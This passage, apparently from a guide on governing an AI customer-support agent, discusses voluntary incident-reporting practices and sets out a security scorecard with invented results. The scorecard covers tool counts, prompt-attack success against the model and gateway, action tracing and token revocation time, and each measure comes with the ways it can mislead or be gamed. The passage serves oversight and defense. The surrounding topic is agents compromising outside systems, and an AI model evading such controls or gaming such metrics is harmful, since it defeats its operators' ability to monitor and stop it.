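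The agencies do ask operators to set up a channel for outside reports, notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with those companies' investigators. But these steps are voluntary, and they depend on the operator noticing first, since victims may notice nothing, as in Anthropic's tests. Parnes is therefore right that the practices offer potential victims little they can use on their own. The support agent's company is also a potential victim, and should watch for unusual logins to its customer database from any account, including suppliers' accounts.

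### A scorecard for the support agent

A short scorecard can show whether the controls are improving. The results below are invented, apart from the tool counts and the inventory estimate, which come from the earlier calculations:

| Measure | Result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | 80 of an estimated 100 agents in the company | The true total may be higher, and the missing agents may be the most dangerous |
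| Unused tools | None of 5, down from 15 of 20 | A necessary tool can still have too much power |
| Attack success | None of 300 attempts, so at most about 1% | The bound covers only the attacks tried, and one attempt at a time |
| Traceable actions | 96 of 100 sampled | The four others may be the ones that matter |
| Time to revoke | 11 minutes | It leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem |

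Staff have to draw the sample for traceable actions from the billing system and the mail server. If they drew it from the agent's own log, it would contain only logged actions, and they would report 100% even if the log was incomplete. They should try to trace each refund or email in the sample back to a ticket, an agent version and a policy decision. Someone also has to investigate each of the four failures, which could be gaps in the logging or refunds made by a thief with a stolen token.

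Time to revoke should run from the decision to stop an agent until every system rejects its tokens. If an administrator disables the account after one minute, but a token issued just before that works for another ten, the time to revoke is eleven minutes. Counting only until the account is disabled would give one minute. The slowest system matters more than the average, because an attacker can use any token that still works.

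A developer can easily reduce the number of unused tools without making the agent safer. Merging the customer lookup and the refund tool, for example, would lower the count from five to four but leave the agent's rights unchanged. Removing a tool because it went unused last month can also cause trouble if the company needs it every December.

The attack success rate is the easiest figure to make look good, because testers can reuse attacks that have already failed. The scorecard should give the date of the newest attacks, the number of attempts per scenario, and separate results with and without the gateway. If the model resists 98% of attacks and the gateway stops the rest, the gateway has been tested on only a few attacks, and a new model could let through more than it can stop.

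An overall grade would make the scorecard less useful because a good result for unused tools could offset a slow revocation. The head of customer support needs to see the five results separately in time to decide whether to renew the agent's account before it expires on 31 March 2027.
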